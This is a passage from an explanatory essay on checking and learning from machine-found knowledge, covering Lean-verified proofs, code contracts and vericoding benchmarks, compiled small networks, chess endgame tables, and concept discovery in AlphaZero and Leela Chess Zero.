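The exponent theorem also has a proof in Lean. Its formal statement, which Maier describes as short and readable, defines an algorithm as a list of additions, subtractions and multiplications, each counted as one step. The outputs must equal the matrix product as an exact identity. The theorem is that the best achievable exponent is 9/4 over every field. Unlike the paper, the Lean version does not allow division, although Strassen proved in 1973 that division makes no difference to the exponent over infinite fields. It also omits the paper's lower bound, for every n, of n^(9/4)/2 multiplications or divisions to multiply n-by-n matrices.

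Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (2026) describes an independent rebuild of the proof, which has 257,771 lines in 592 files. Two separately written checkers accepted the proof, which uses no axioms beyond Lean's three standard ones.

A proof checker confirms each step regardless of who wrote it, so nobody needs to know how OpenAI's model came up with the argument. People do still have to judge the statement being proved. Epoch AI, a research group that maintains a set of 68 open problems in Lean, likewise says that passing Lean's checks is enough provided that someone has formalized the problem correctly. AI systems wrote 18 of the statements, and the group was seeking more expert review in case some contain errors. For the 9/4 theorem, a sceptical reader can concentrate on the definitions and skip the quarter of a million lines.

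The origin of a proof still matters when no such check exists. OpenAI's first release of AI-written mathematics in October contained 722 manuscripts on 372 groups of problems. *What the Machine Invented* (Xie, 2026) looked at 38 of the most prominent groups and listed a Lean proof of the main result for 19. OpenAI later withdrew three algebraic geometry manuscripts, none of which had a Lean proof, because of a sign error.

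Checking is also much faster than understanding. The computer scientist Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, treats the AI companies' proofs as correct unless evidence shows otherwise, but thinks people may take years to understand them. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI's AI Quietly Solved a 1970s Maths Problem*, recounts that two outside mathematicians noticed something the publisher of the 9/4 paper had missed. One step in the paper also settles an old question about Boolean circuits, which are networks of simple yes-or-no switches. The step implies that the number of switches needed to tell whether a list contains a repeat grows faster than the length of the list. Xie and Pass are extracting reusable ideas from proofs, which is easier than extracting them from trained networks because a proof is at least written as a sequence of reasons.

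### Contracts for code

Tegmark uses *vericoding* to mean having an AI system write both code and a proof that the code meets a person's specification. The specification is a contract that states what the code may assume about its inputs and what it must guarantee about its outputs. Tegmark's success rates of 27% in Lean, 44% in Rust and 82% in Dafny come from *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025), a collection of about 12,500 contracts. The tasks differ between languages, so differences in these rates do not reflect the languages alone, but Dafny does make proofs easier by passing many steps to an automatic solver.

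Completing a proof for code that already exists is easier. On 782 such tasks in Dafny, the best single model succeeded in 89.2% of cases, and at least one model succeeded in 96.8%. Adding a plain-language description to the contract did not help in a test on 157 tasks. Nine models together solved 87.3% of the Dafny tasks from the contract alone and 86.6% with the description, and in Rust the share fell from 46.8% to 37.8%. All these scores are for models from 2025. Given the Lean proof of the 9/4 theorem, the 27% figure probably no longer reflects what the best models can do in Lean.

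A higher success rate does not help if the contract asks for the wrong thing. Suppose someone wants a program that sorts a list of numbers and writes this contract:

for all positions i < j, output[i] ≤ output[j].

If the contract for a sorting program requires only that the output be in order, a program that always returns an empty list meets it, because an empty list has no two numbers in the wrong order. The proof takes one line, and any proof checker will accept it. If the contract also requires the output to be as long as the input, a program can meet it by returning all zeros. The contract rules out everything except sorting only when it also requires every number to appear in the output exactly as often as in the input.

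A contract can also be empty because its assumptions never hold. Any program satisfies "if x is greater than 5 and less than 3, return the right answer". Theorems in pure mathematics can be empty in the same way. Go Check Yourself formalized the result about lists and circuits as a theorem that every circuit for the task must be larger than a certain size. If the formal definition had accidentally excluded all circuits that do the task, the theorem would have been true but worthless, so the site also proved that circuits meeting the definition exist.

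Sorting can be completely defined in one sentence, so a careful reader can find these gaps. Requests in ordinary language are harder to turn into contracts, and some benchmarks test whether models can do it. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) lists VERINA, which asks for the code, the contract and the proof. VERINA's developers compared each contract with a reference to find any that accept wrong outputs, as the first sorting contract does, or reject right ones. In their 2025 results, OpenAI's o4-mini wrote correct code for 61.4% of the tasks and a sound and complete contract for 51.0%, but a valid proof for only 3.6%. *VerifyThisBench* (2025) starts from a description in English and requires the code, contract and proof to succeed together. The models tested passed less than 4% of the time.

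Proof writing was the bottleneck in those tests, and it has since improved enormously. But the proof checker will not report a wrong contract. A benchmark can detect the error by comparing the contract with a reference, but someone who already had a correct contract would not need a model to write one. In practice, a person has to read the contract and decide whether it matches what they meant, so it has to be readable even if the code and the proof are not.

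### Functions that resist a contract

Suppose an email program should flag urgent messages. A contract could require it to flag every message that contains the word "urgent" or a deadline today, but it would then flag an advert for the last day of a sale and miss a note that a relative is in hospital. In *Program-as-Weights*, Zhang, Hotsko and colleagues (2026) call such tasks *fuzzy functions* because people find them intuitive but cannot fully capture them in exact rules. Programmers often handle these tasks by sending each input to a large language model over the internet. This costs money, and the results may change when the provider changes the model.

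Zhang and colleagues propose to compile the function into a small network instead. The user describes the function in English, and a language model with 4 billion parameters rewrites the description clearly and adds a few examples. A second model of the same size then produces an adapter, a set of about 38 million extra weights that specialises a smaller model, with 0.6 billion parameters, for this one function. The smaller model stays the same for every function and runs on the user's computer. The adapter is a 23 MB file that programmers can store, share and call like any other software.

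The word "compile" suggests a stronger guarantee than this process can offer. Someone can prove that an ordinary compiler preserves a program's meaning, because the programming language defines that meaning exactly. Zhang and colleagues call the English description a specification, but no machine can work out from "classify if this is urgent" which answers are acceptable for every message, so the compiled network has no exact meaning to preserve.

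They therefore test the networks on examples. GPT-5.2 wrote the descriptions, inputs and reference answers, and the main test keeps only examples on which GPT-5-mini gave the same answer. The small network matched the reference exactly in 73.8% of cases, compared with 68.7% for a model with about 50 times as many parameters that received the description directly. When people answered 100 of the test questions, they agreed with the reference 92 times, so the references are reasonable but not perfect. Filtering out disagreements also removes many of the borderline messages that a real inbox contains. On 1,618 descriptions submitted by users, the network scored 50.7% and the larger model 51.9%.

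People might accept weights they cannot read because compiled networks can answer some examples correctly when written code fails. Zhang and colleagues had a language model write Python code for 100 of the descriptions, each with four test examples. For 33 of the descriptions, the code failed all four examples, while the compiled networks answered 63.6% of those examples correctly. This fits Marr's idea that some problems have no short theory, although better Python code might have answered more of them correctly.

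A follow-up paper, *Compile by Training* (Deng, Nie and Shieber, 2026), describes a method that takes about a minute per function instead of a few seconds. Larger models write examples of the desired behaviour, and the system trains the adapter on them. On a set of descriptions that the faster method had handled badly, accuracy rose from 22.4% to 83.6%. GPT-5.5 graded the answers, and its grades matched the researchers' own in 97.7% of 128 cases. Both the examples and the grades therefore come mostly from language models, with people checking small samples. Deng and colleagues warn that the trained network may inherit errors from the models that wrote its examples, and advise anyone who needs guaranteed correctness to validate the outputs or keep conventional code in control.

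Ordinary code can enforce some partial specifications on these networks' output. For instance, it can reject any answer other than "urgent" or "not urgent". Deng and colleagues built a demonstration in which a compiled network turns requests such as "jump twice, then dance" into a short program for an animated figure, and the browser checks that the program is valid before running it. The network produced the expected sequence for 43 of 44 requests. But a program that makes the figure jump once and then dance is also valid, so the browser would run it too. Likewise, an urgent message marked "not urgent" passes the check on the answer's form, and someone has to read the message to find the mistake.

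## Chess endgame tables that nobody could turn into rules

People can recognise an urgent email without being able to write down the rule they use. In chess positions with only a few pieces, the laws of chess define the right move exactly and a computer can list it for every position, but the list may not help anyone to play. Making the list involves no learning, so it isolates the question of whether people have to understand correct play before anyone can verify it.

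### Working backwards from checkmate

For every arrangement of a few pieces, an endgame table records whether a player can force a win and how many moves it takes. The program that builds the table starts from positions where the game is already over. Suppose White has a king and queen and Black has only a king. Each square is named by a letter for its column and a number for its row.

1. The program marks every position in which Black is in checkmate. One has White's king on c6, the queen on b7 and Black's king on b8. Another has the queen on d7 and Black's king on d8.
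2. It marks every position from which White can reach a checkmate in one move. If White's king is on c6 and the queen is on h7, the queen mates on b7 when Black's king is on b8, and on d7 when it is on d8.
3. It marks every position in which Black is to move and all of Black's legal moves lead to a position from step 2. If Black's king is on c8, it can go only to b8 or d8, because White's king guards b7, c7 and d7. Both moves lose.
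4. It marks every position from which White can reach one from step 3. If White's king is on c5 instead of c6, it can move to c6, so this is a mate in two.

The program repeats the last two steps until it finds nothing new. When a capture is possible, it looks up the result in a table for fewer pieces. If d is the number of moves White needs, the marked positions obey two rules:

White to move: d = 1 + the smallest d among the positions White can reach

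Black to move: d = the largest d among the positions Black can reach

The laws of chess determine which positions are checkmates, and each later entry depends only on entries that are already correct. White can never force a win from an unmarked position, so those entries are correct too. On White's turn, no move leads to a marked position, and on Black's turn, at least one move avoids them, unless the game has already ended in a draw. This argument covers every entry, although nobody has looked at most of them.

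The proof applies to the method, but a particular file can still contain mistakes. Michie and Hayes-Michie (1988), in *Semi-Automatic Methods of Knowledge Enhancement*, wrote that the only known way to validate a table was to build another from scratch and compare the two. They also spent about five months debugging software that used one of these tables after moving it to new computers, partly because the new machines stored bytes in a different order. Builders now also run a separate program that checks whether each entry is consistent with the entries for positions one move away.

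Each additional piece multiplies the number of positions by about 60. Tables now cover all endgames with up to seven pieces, about 424 trillion positions. According to *Computer-Assisted Proving of Combinatorial Conjectures Over Finite Domains* (2018), the winning side in one of these positions needs 545 moves to force mate against the best defence.

### Two bishops against a knight

In 1851 the chess writers Josef Kling and Bernhard Horwitz concluded that a king and two bishops could not beat a king and knight except in trivial cases. According to Muggleton's *Inductive Acquisition of Expert Knowledge* (1986), nobody contested this for more than a century. Then Ken Thompson of Bell Laboratories computed a table for the endgame, which showed that the side with the bishops can force a win from almost every position, though this can take as many as 66 moves. The chess magazine EG announced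 the result in 1983.

The table's specification also differed from the rules of tournament chess. Under the fifty-move rule, a player can claim a draw after 50 moves by each side without a capture or a pawn move. This endgame has no pawns, so Black could claim a draw before White completed a 66-move win. Thompson's table correctly showed whether White could win with no limit on moves, but a tournament player needed to know whether White could win under the fifty-move rule. The chess authorities later allowed exceptions to the rule, but removed them when computers found longer wins. Some modern tables separately mark the wins that the rule turns into draws.

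### What John Roycroft managed to learn

Thompson's file had about 121 million entries. Reading one every second, without sleeping, would take almost four years. The laws of chess and the program that works backwards from checkmate together give a much shorter exact description, but no player can carry out that calculation at the board. A useful set of rules would have to be short enough to remember and easy enough to apply.

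Donald Michie, a pioneer of machine learning, looked for such rules at the Turing Institute in Glasgow. The expert in the study was John Roycroft, the editor of EG, whom Michie and Hayes-Michie call the world's foremost endgame scholar. Roycroft studied the endgame intensively and tried to describe one long win as five phases of play. The researchers then tested how well he could play the endgame. Michie and Hayes-Michie report that he could not master all of it but had achieved "at least partial mastery". Michie and his colleague Ivan Bratko discussed the work in *Ideas on Knowledge Synthesis Stemming from the KBBKN Endgame* (1987), where KBBKN stands for king and two bishops against king and knight.

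Muggleton, whose thesis Michie supervised, worked with Roycroft on a small part of the problem, the beginning of one 66-move win. A white bishop is stuck in the corner on h1, next to Black's knight on g2, and White has 12 moves to free the bishop. White's other bishop keeps Black's king away while White's king heads for h3 to help attack the knight.

Roycroft explained this with sample sequences of moves and a commentary. Muggleton turned Roycroft's adjectives into four yes-or-no questions, such as whether the cornered bishop can move, and his verbs into four actions, such as taking the knight. A learning program then combined six sequences into a strategy with five states, each with a simple rule for choosing the next move. Muggleton added seven more sequences to deal with poor play by Black.

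Roycroft found the resulting strategy intuitively correct. His judgment is good evidence that an expert could understand the strategy, but weaker evidence that it always works, since it came from his own account. The researchers planned to compare his descriptions with Thompson's table later. Muggleton also acknowledged that covering the whole endgame would take much more work.

Michie and Hayes-Michie next tried an endgame they considered even harder, king and queen against king and two bishops. They sent 13 grandmasters a 71-move win from Thompson's table and asked them to divide it into phases. Only three replied, and all three asked that nobody use their comments publicly. Michie and Hayes-Michie thought the problem's complexity had awed the other ten, but some may have been too busy to reply.

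None of this proves that a short set of rules is impossible, although these endgames may be Type 2 problems in Marr's sense.

### Correct rules that experts could not read

Learning programs had already produced complete rules for simpler endgames. In the late 1970s Ross Quinlan developed ID3, a program that learns a *decision tree* from examples. A decision tree is a set of questions about a position, in which each answer leads to another question or to a verdict such as "won" or "drawn". Muggleton reports that exhaustive checks proved Quinlan's trees correct and that the trees ran five times faster than hand-written programs, but chess experts found them completely incomprehensible.

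These trees are learned solutions that meet a complete specification. They show that a solution can be proved correct without people understanding it, even when it consists of explicit questions. Each question may be easy to understand, but a person can still get lost among so many and fail to see what any branch has to do with chess.

Alen Shapiro and Tim Niblett dealt with this by *structured induction*. A chess expert first divides the problem into smaller questions, and the learning program then finds a separate decision tree for each. Muggleton illustrates the advantage with a simpler problem, deciding whether an even number of switches are on. With eight switches, a single tree has to test every switch, so it has 2⁸ = 256 endpoints. If the switches are instead divided into halves, and the halves into pairs, seven small trees are enough. Each combines two yes-or-no answers and has four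 endpoints, for a total of 28.

Shapiro applied the method to king and pawn against king and rook, with the pawn one step from becoming a queen. Shapiro and the chess specialist Danny Kopec worked out how to divide the problem, and Kopec suggested 36 basic features for describing a position. These features reduced the endgame's roughly 200,000 positions to about 3,000 different descriptions. Because the descriptions cover the whole endgame, a computer can check the rules against all of them.

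This made the rules comprehensible only if the expert divided the problem finely enough. Shapiro found that the program's rules became unreadable when any one part needed more than seven examples. Michie later argued that dividing problems this way keeps the result transparent, and that machine learning researchers had neglected it by concentrating on performance.

The method also required a person who knew a sensible way to divide the problem. Muggleton therefore wrote two programs, Duce and CIGOL, that suggest intermediate concepts for a person to name or reject. In one session, a user gave CIGOL two illegal positions with White's rook on h1, one with the kings on c4 and d5 and the other with the kings on c5 and d6. CIGOL first proposed that every position with the rook on h1 and the kings in columns c and d was illegal. The user rejected this because the kings could be far apart. CIGOL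 then proposed a new relation that held between rows 4 and 5 and between rows 5 and 6, which the user named "adjacent".

This process needed the person's judgment. Michie and Hayes-Michie report that a version of the software that accepted every suggestion automatically usually included false generalisations. On Shapiro's endgame, Bratko accepted concepts that Duce proposed and named them "delayed queening" and "mate threat".

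For some endgames, the same rules can be both easy to learn and suitable for proof. *Computer-Assisted Proving of Combinatorial Conjectures Over Finite Domains* examines a strategy for king and rook against king in which White tries to shrink the rectangle available to Black's king. The "room" in this rectangle is its length plus its width, so reducing it from 3 by 5 squares to 3 by 4 lowers the room from 8 to 7. A beginner can remember the aim, and a computer can check the strategy on all 175,168 legal positions with White to move.

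### Michie's three grades of machine learning

In 1988 Michie proposed three grades of machine learning that take account of understanding as well as accuracy. *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations* (2018) summarises them as follows:

| Grade | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Weak | The system's predictions improve as it receives more data |
| Strong | The system also states what it has learned in symbolic form |
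| Ultra-strong | The system also teaches people what it has learned, so that they perform better than people who study only the data |

Quinlan's decision trees meet the strong criterion because they are written in symbols, but experts who cannot understand them are unlikely to learn much from them. The criteria don't apply to Thompson's table because no system learned it. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning in games, classes most modern machine learning as weak, including the Go program AlphaGo. Researchers have since tried to teach grandmasters concepts from AlphaZero, a related program that plays chess.

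The grades and a proof of correctness do not require each other. Michie and Hayes-Michie nevertheless thought it dangerous to automate tasks such as air-traffic control with knowledge that people and computers could not both interpret. This concern has little force for a chess table whose specification is complete. It matters more when the specification may have left something out, because someone who understands the rules might notice the omission.

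### Trials with human learners

Michie's highest grade requires an experiment with people, and in 2018 Muggleton and colleagues published definitions that made one possible. *Survey of explainable machine learning with visual and granular methods beyond quasi-explanations* (2020) sets them out. Participants study a program briefly, then classify new, randomly chosen cases without looking at it again. The *inspection time* is the average time they spend studying the program, and its *comprehensibility* for that group of people is their average accuracy. A program that computer scientists find comprehensible may therefore be incomprehensible to schoolchildren.

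To find out whether the program teaches people anything, researchers compare two groups:

benefit = accuracy after studying examples and the program − accuracy after studying examples alone

The second group, which sees only the examples, is necessary because people might work out the rule without help. Muggleton and colleagues used logic programs, which express what a system has learned as relations between objects, such as "grandparent" defined in terms of "parent". People who studied a machine-learned program as well as the examples classified new cases more accurately than people who had only the examples. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) calls this the first experimental demonstration of ultra-strong machine learning. The trial involved nothing as complicated as the two-bishops endgame, so it does not show that people could learn Thompson's table this way.

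Being given a rule can also make people do worse. Lun Ai (2020), in *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*, tested machine-learned rules for simple two-person games. The study drew on cognitive science to define a "cognitive window", which separates explanations people can use from those that are too demanding. People given rules within the window did significantly better than people who taught themselves, while those given rules outside it did significantly worse. Even a correct rule can have this effect if it takes too many steps to carry out mentally, because a learner may abandon a simpler method that was working reasonably well.

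The order in which people meet new concepts may also affect what they learn. *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching* (2022) investigated this using sorting tasks. A score for a single program cannot capture such an effect.

Language models can turn symbolic rules into fluent prose, but that prose doesn't necessarily teach well. *Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (2025) tested whether explanations written by language models could teach people a strategy for active learning, which means choosing which example to ask about next. The researchers measured how accurately people made predictions, because people's reports of their own understanding can be misleading. By that measure, the explanations did not yet meet Michie's criterion.

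## Teaching grandmasters concepts from AlphaZero

The rules of chess fully specify a win, but nobody can compute the best move for a full board. Endgame tables stop at seven pieces, and a game starts with 32. DeepMind's AlphaZero played against itself, without seeing any human games, to learn which positions lead to a win and to estimate the best move. Its neural network takes a position and outputs a probability for each move and a predicted result. A tree search then uses the network to explore possible continuations before choosing a move.

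AlphaZero plays far better than any person, so its network may contain ideas that would improve human play. Nobody wrote those ideas into the network, so someone has to find them and put them in a form players can use.

### Human concepts inside the network

McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, took concepts that people already had and expressed each one as a function of the position, such as whether a player still has both bishops or how safe the king is. For each function they trained a *linear probe*, a formula that multiplies the numbers in one layer of the network by fixed weights and adds up the results. If the sum predicts the function's value on new positions, that layer contains the information in an easily readable form.

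Probes could at least partly recover many human concepts, often only after about 32,000 of the million training steps. McGrath and colleagues also estimated how much each piece contributes to the network's predictions, and the values ended up close to the ones players commonly use.

A probe can detect information that the network never uses, so these results show only correlation. Probes also detect only the concepts that researchers think to test for. When McGrath and colleagues searched for patterns without a list of human concepts, they could not explain most of the ones they found in the later layers. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar pattern in another chess network of grandmaster strength. Its early layers encode human concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy, but its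 deeper layers do so with only 50–65%.

### A concept as a list of weights

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, searched AlphaZero's later layers for ideas that people do not have. The journal version is *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025). They define a concept as a unit of knowledge that one player can pass on to another to help with a task. They represent each concept as a list of weights v, one for each number in a layer. The concept's score in a position is v · z, the sum of the layer's numbers z multiplied by their weights, as in a probe.

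A probe needs labelled positions, and nobody can label positions for a concept that nobody knows. Schut and colleagues instead compared the line of play that AlphaZero's search chose with a line that it rejected. They looked for

the v with the smallest |v₁| + |v₂| + … such that v · zₜ⁺ ≥ v · zₜ⁻ for every t from 1 to T,

where zₜ⁺ stands for the layer's numbers after t moves of the chosen line, and zₜ⁻ for the same numbers after t moves of the rejected line. In words, the concept must score at least as high at every step of the chosen line as at the same step of the rejected one. Keeping the total size of the weights small makes most of them zero, so the concept depends on only a few of the layer's numbers. Read literally, the formula also accepts a v made up entirely of zeros, so a working version has to require a higher score by some margin.

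Suppose a layer has only three numbers, the required margin is 1 and each line lasts two moves:

| | Chosen line | Rejected line |
|---|---|---|
| After one move | (3, 4, 2) | (2, 5, 2) |
| After two moves | (5, 1, 3) | (4, 1, 4) |

The weights (1, 0, 0) give scores of 3 against 2 and 5 against 4, so they meet both conditions with a total size of 1. The weights (0, −1, −1) also meet both, with scores of −6 against −7 and −4 against −5, but their total size is 2. The method therefore returns (1, 0, 0), and the concept is whatever the first number measures, though the calculation doesn't show what that is in chess terms.

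The layer that Schut and colleagues studied most has 16,384 numbers, and a single pair of lines gives only a few conditions, so many different v would fit. They narrowed the choice by adding rejected lines that branch off at later moves. They also reversed the inequality to find plans that work by preventing something, and ignored pairs of lines the search had rated about equally.

### Which concepts survived

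Many candidate concepts were familiar ideas or applied to only one position. To favour advanced ideas, Schut and colleagues started from positions in which two versions of AlphaZero preferred different moves. The versions were 75 points apart on the Elo rating scale, so the stronger one would be expected to score about 61% against the other. The researchers then tested whether each concept could be taught to a weaker network.

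1. They found *prototypes* of the concept, meaning other positions in which the same v scores higher along AlphaZero's chosen line than along a rejected one.
2. As a student they took an earlier version of AlphaZero's network, the latest one that agreed with the final version on the best move in fewer than 20% of the prototypes.
3. They trained the student to match the final network's move probabilities on some of the prototypes.
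4. They measured how often the two networks agreed on the remaining prototypes.

This stage removed 97.6% of the candidates. For the concepts that passed, a student trained for 50 rounds on a small set of prototypes reached a level that took ordinary self-play between 10,000 and 250,000 training steps. Students trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games improved much less. However, the students trained on prototypes also did better when the test positions were random, so some of what they learned was general chess skill unrelated to the particular concept.

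The other filter removed concepts that human games already contain. Schut and colleagues ran positions from grandmasters' games and from AlphaZero's own games through the network. In the layer they studied most, AlphaZero's games varied in 8,269 independent directions and the human games in 7,857, a difference of about 5%. They then tried to rebuild each v from the main directions in each set and calculated

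novelty = error using human games − error using AlphaZero's games.

They kept a concept only if this was positive for every number of directions they used, which removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts. Of every 1,000 candidates, about 24 passed the first filter and 17 or 18 passed both.

This measure is probably biased towards judging the concepts novel, because they came from AlphaZero's games. It also compares positions that occurred in games, so it would count an idea as new if grandmasters knew it but seldom had the chance to use it. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that judging novelty is partly subjective, since an idea that seems new may be a familiar one in an unfamiliar setting.

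### Provoking a pawn to move one square

In one puzzle, White has to choose a ninth move. The grandmaster who tried it moved a bishop to e3, which follows the usual advice to bring pieces out and control the centre. AlphaZero moves the bishop to g5 instead. Black attacks it by advancing a pawn to h6, and White retreats the bishop to e3, the square the grandmaster chose. White has apparently wasted a move, and the only difference is that Black's pawn is now on h6.

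Whether the pawn is on h6 or its original square matters five moves later. In AlphaZero's main line, Black castles and the players exchange pieces on d4, leaving White's queen there. When a black knight moves to g4, White captures it with a pawn, lets Black's bishop take the queen, and then recaptures the bishop. White has given up nine points for six on the usual scale, with no immediate checkmate to justify it, and goes on developing pieces. According to Schut and colleagues, White stands better because the pawn on h6 leaves Black's king vulnerable, but White would be losing if the pawn were still on its original square.

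In another puzzle for the same concept, White moves the queen to d2 and later pushes a pawn to b4, in front of White's own king. The grandmaster understood the plan after seeing it and called the pawn move "not natural". Schut and colleagues describe the common idea as using tactical threats against the opponent's weaknesses to achieve long-term goals. They admit it is unclear exactly what the positions share, or what makes them a distinct concept for AlphaZero. Their description also fits many plans that grandmasters already know, so a player could not use it to decide between the two bishop moves.

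### The study with four grandmasters

Schut and colleagues therefore taught the concepts through examples. They recruited four grandmasters who hold or have held world championship titles and gave each a different set of three or four concepts. In the first phase, the players solved four puzzles per concept. In the second, they saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred continuations, but no name or explanation of the concept. In the third, they solved new puzzles for the same concepts. The researchers randomly divided the puzzles between the first and third phases.

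| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 16 (44%) |
| All | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 52 (46%) |

The journal's table gives the last player's second score as 7 of 15, but 7 of 16 fits both the stated gain of 6 percentage points and the 44% in the 2023 version. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level on three and fell on two. On the concept with the bishop move, the player's score rose from zero to two out of four.

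### What the improvement could mean

All four players improved, but if each had been equally likely to do better or worse on the second set of puzzles, all four would still have improved one time in 16. The average gain per concept was 0.85 puzzles. Schut and colleagues report a standard error of 0.12 and call the gain statistically significant, but the published results imply a larger error. With eight gains and two losses, for a net gain of 11 puzzles, the usual formula gives a standard error of at least 0.32. That makes the average gain less than three times its standard error, instead of seven times.

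A bigger problem is that the grandmasters had no control group. Four others could have studied AlphaZero's solutions to random positions and then taken the same final test. Schut and colleagues made this comparison only for the student networks, which improved somewhat even with random positions. Without a control group, nobody can tell how much the players gained from the particular concepts and how much from watching AlphaZero play for an hour or more. The players may also have noticed that the answers tended to be strange and started to look for strange moves. Schut and colleagues raise this possibility, but argue that players at this level routinely look for non-obvious ideas and would be less affected than weaker ones. They also mention that puzzles vary in difficulty and that players may have overthought some answers.

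An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. AlphaZero is strong enough to make this a reasonable standard, but its move is not necessarily the best one. McGrath and colleagues trained AlphaZero four times from different random starting weights and looked at a well-known opening position with two replies that many experts consider equally good. Before any search, the four networks gave one of the replies probabilities of 5.5%, 92.8%, 88.9% and 7.7%. In such a position, the answer key would depend on which network supplied it. Search and the exclusion of nearly equal lines should make this less common in the puzzles, but cannot rule it out.

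Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept and say that statistical conclusions would need a larger one. They published all the puzzles, so anyone can check AlphaZero's answers with another engine. They could not share AlphaZero's code and games, which are proprietary, or the players' individual answers, which are private.

The players probably did learn something from the network, since they found more of its moves in positions they had not seen before. What they learned exists as 13 lists of weights, a set of puzzles and whatever the players remember. There is no rule to check it against, so it also falls short of Michie's ultra-strong criterion, which also requires the system to state what it has learned in symbols. The study did not prove anything about how AlphaZero plays, such as that moving the bishop to g5 is White's best move. AlphaZero's victories cannot replace such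 a proof, since people have beaten superhuman Go programs by steering them into positions that the programs misjudge.

### Explanations written as programs

The grandmasters were also unusually well equipped to learn from raw lines of play. *Chess variation entropy and engine relevance for humans* (2025) concludes that engines often recommend sequences that most players can't take in, and that engines should present their evaluations differently.

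Press and Golubev (2026), in *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs*, try to put the ideas into words and code. A language model proposes *motifs*, which are short Python functions that return true or false for a position. For example, "the player to move is ahead in material" is true in 61.5% of a large set of winning positions and 5.5% of losing ones. Their program, BinProp, keeps a motif if it is more common in winning positions and does not overlap too much with those already found. To explain why the engine Stockfish prefers one move to another, BinProp selects motifs that tend to be true after the better move and false after the worse one.

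Because motifs are explicit, Press and Golubev could test them on positions not used to choose them. For each of 100 positions from master games, they used eight later positions that followed the better move, eight that followed the worse move, and eight in which the player made the better move but later lost the advantage through a mistake. A motif's score is its lowest accuracy on the three groups. The motif "Black has a pawn on d6" may separate the first two groups perfectly, but it scores zero if it is still true after the later mistake.

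Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 averaged 3.1% when Press and Golubev simply asked it for motifs and 29.6% with BinProp, the best result of the eight models. The improvement is large, but the score is still low. A rule that answered at random would average about 35% on this test, because its accuracy on each group of eight would usually be near a half. Readable rules often score lower than that because they give the same answer for all the similar positions that come from one game. The library does contain better explanations. Someone who used the test answers to pick the best motif from all eight models' selections each time would average 66%.

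Fifteen titled players also compared BinProp's explanations with those from simple prompting, without knowing which was which. They preferred BinProp's in 59.9% of 232 choices, with a 95% confidence interval from 48.5% to 70.9%, so the preference could be due to chance. BinProp also raised all eight models' scores in Go, where the best average was 31.4%.

Press and Golubev state that their score does not measure whether a motif reproduces the engine's reasoning. People can understand their motifs, which come from the engine's evaluations rather than from inside the network. Schut and colleagues did draw their concepts from inside the network, but those concepts are hard to put into words. Press and Golubev's review of earlier research describes the grandmaster study but mentions no replication of it.

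### Changes in professional Go

Professional players had been studying engines' moves for years without anyone extracting a concept for them. Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026), in *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, looked for the effects of this practice in professional games from 1980 to 2026. They measured what they call strategic tension, which is high when a single move can affect the fate of many groups of stones and disputed areas at once. They calculated it by adding random stones to the board and recording how the Go engine KataGo's predictions of who would own each area shifted together.

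Tension stayed fairly steady until 2007, rose after 2008, peaked between 2016 and 2019 and then settled above its earlier level. The peak came just after AlphaGo, DeepMind's predecessor to AlphaZero, beat a leading professional in 2016. Professionals now play with almost as much tension as Leela Zero, a Go engine modelled on AlphaZero.

However, the rise began eight years before that match. Cerioli and colleagues link its start to earlier Go programs, which had begun to improve at about that time, but a comparison of games across decades cannot separate the influence of programs from other changes in professional play. Greater tension also does not in itself mean better play, since beginners' games have more of it than masters' games, and random moves produce more than professionals do. Cerioli and colleagues distinguish modern professionals' style from beginners' and random play by the distance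 between moves and the number of captures, and on these measures the professionals are close to the engines. This is evidence that professionals' style has moved towards the engines', but it does not identify an idea that the professionals learned.

### Look-ahead inside Leela Chess Zero

Leela Chess Zero is an open-source chess program based on AlphaZero's design, so researchers outside DeepMind can examine it. Like AlphaZero, it combines a neural network with a search. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) switched off the search to test whether the network works out future moves by itself or relies on rules of thumb about the current position.

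The researchers used about 22,500 puzzles that the network solves but a smaller version does not. In one of them, White sacrifices a knight on g6, Black's only reply is to capture it with a pawn, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4. The network has a separate set of internal numbers for each square of the board, so the researchers could change the numbers for one square at a time. They ran the network on a slightly altered position and copied one square's numbers into its calculation for the original position. If the copied numbers change the chosen move, that square held information the network needed.

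The square White moves to on its second move, h4 in the example, was unusually important to the network's choice of first move. Interfering with that square in the tenth layer reduced the odds of the correct first move by about as much as a drop in probability from 50% to 13%. Interfering with the most important unrelated square had less than a third of that effect on the logarithmic scale that Jenner and colleagues used. A probe also predicted White's second move from the network's internal numbers with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a network with random weights.

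This is stronger evidence than a probe alone provides, because changing the information changed the network's output. But Jenner and colleagues do not know precisely how the look-ahead works, and they chose difficult puzzles where look-ahead was likely. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found signs that the network processes positions up to seven moves ahead and considers more than one line, though the extent varies greatly with the position. Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, approximated the network's main components with simpler ones and traced tactical considerations through them in a detailed case study.

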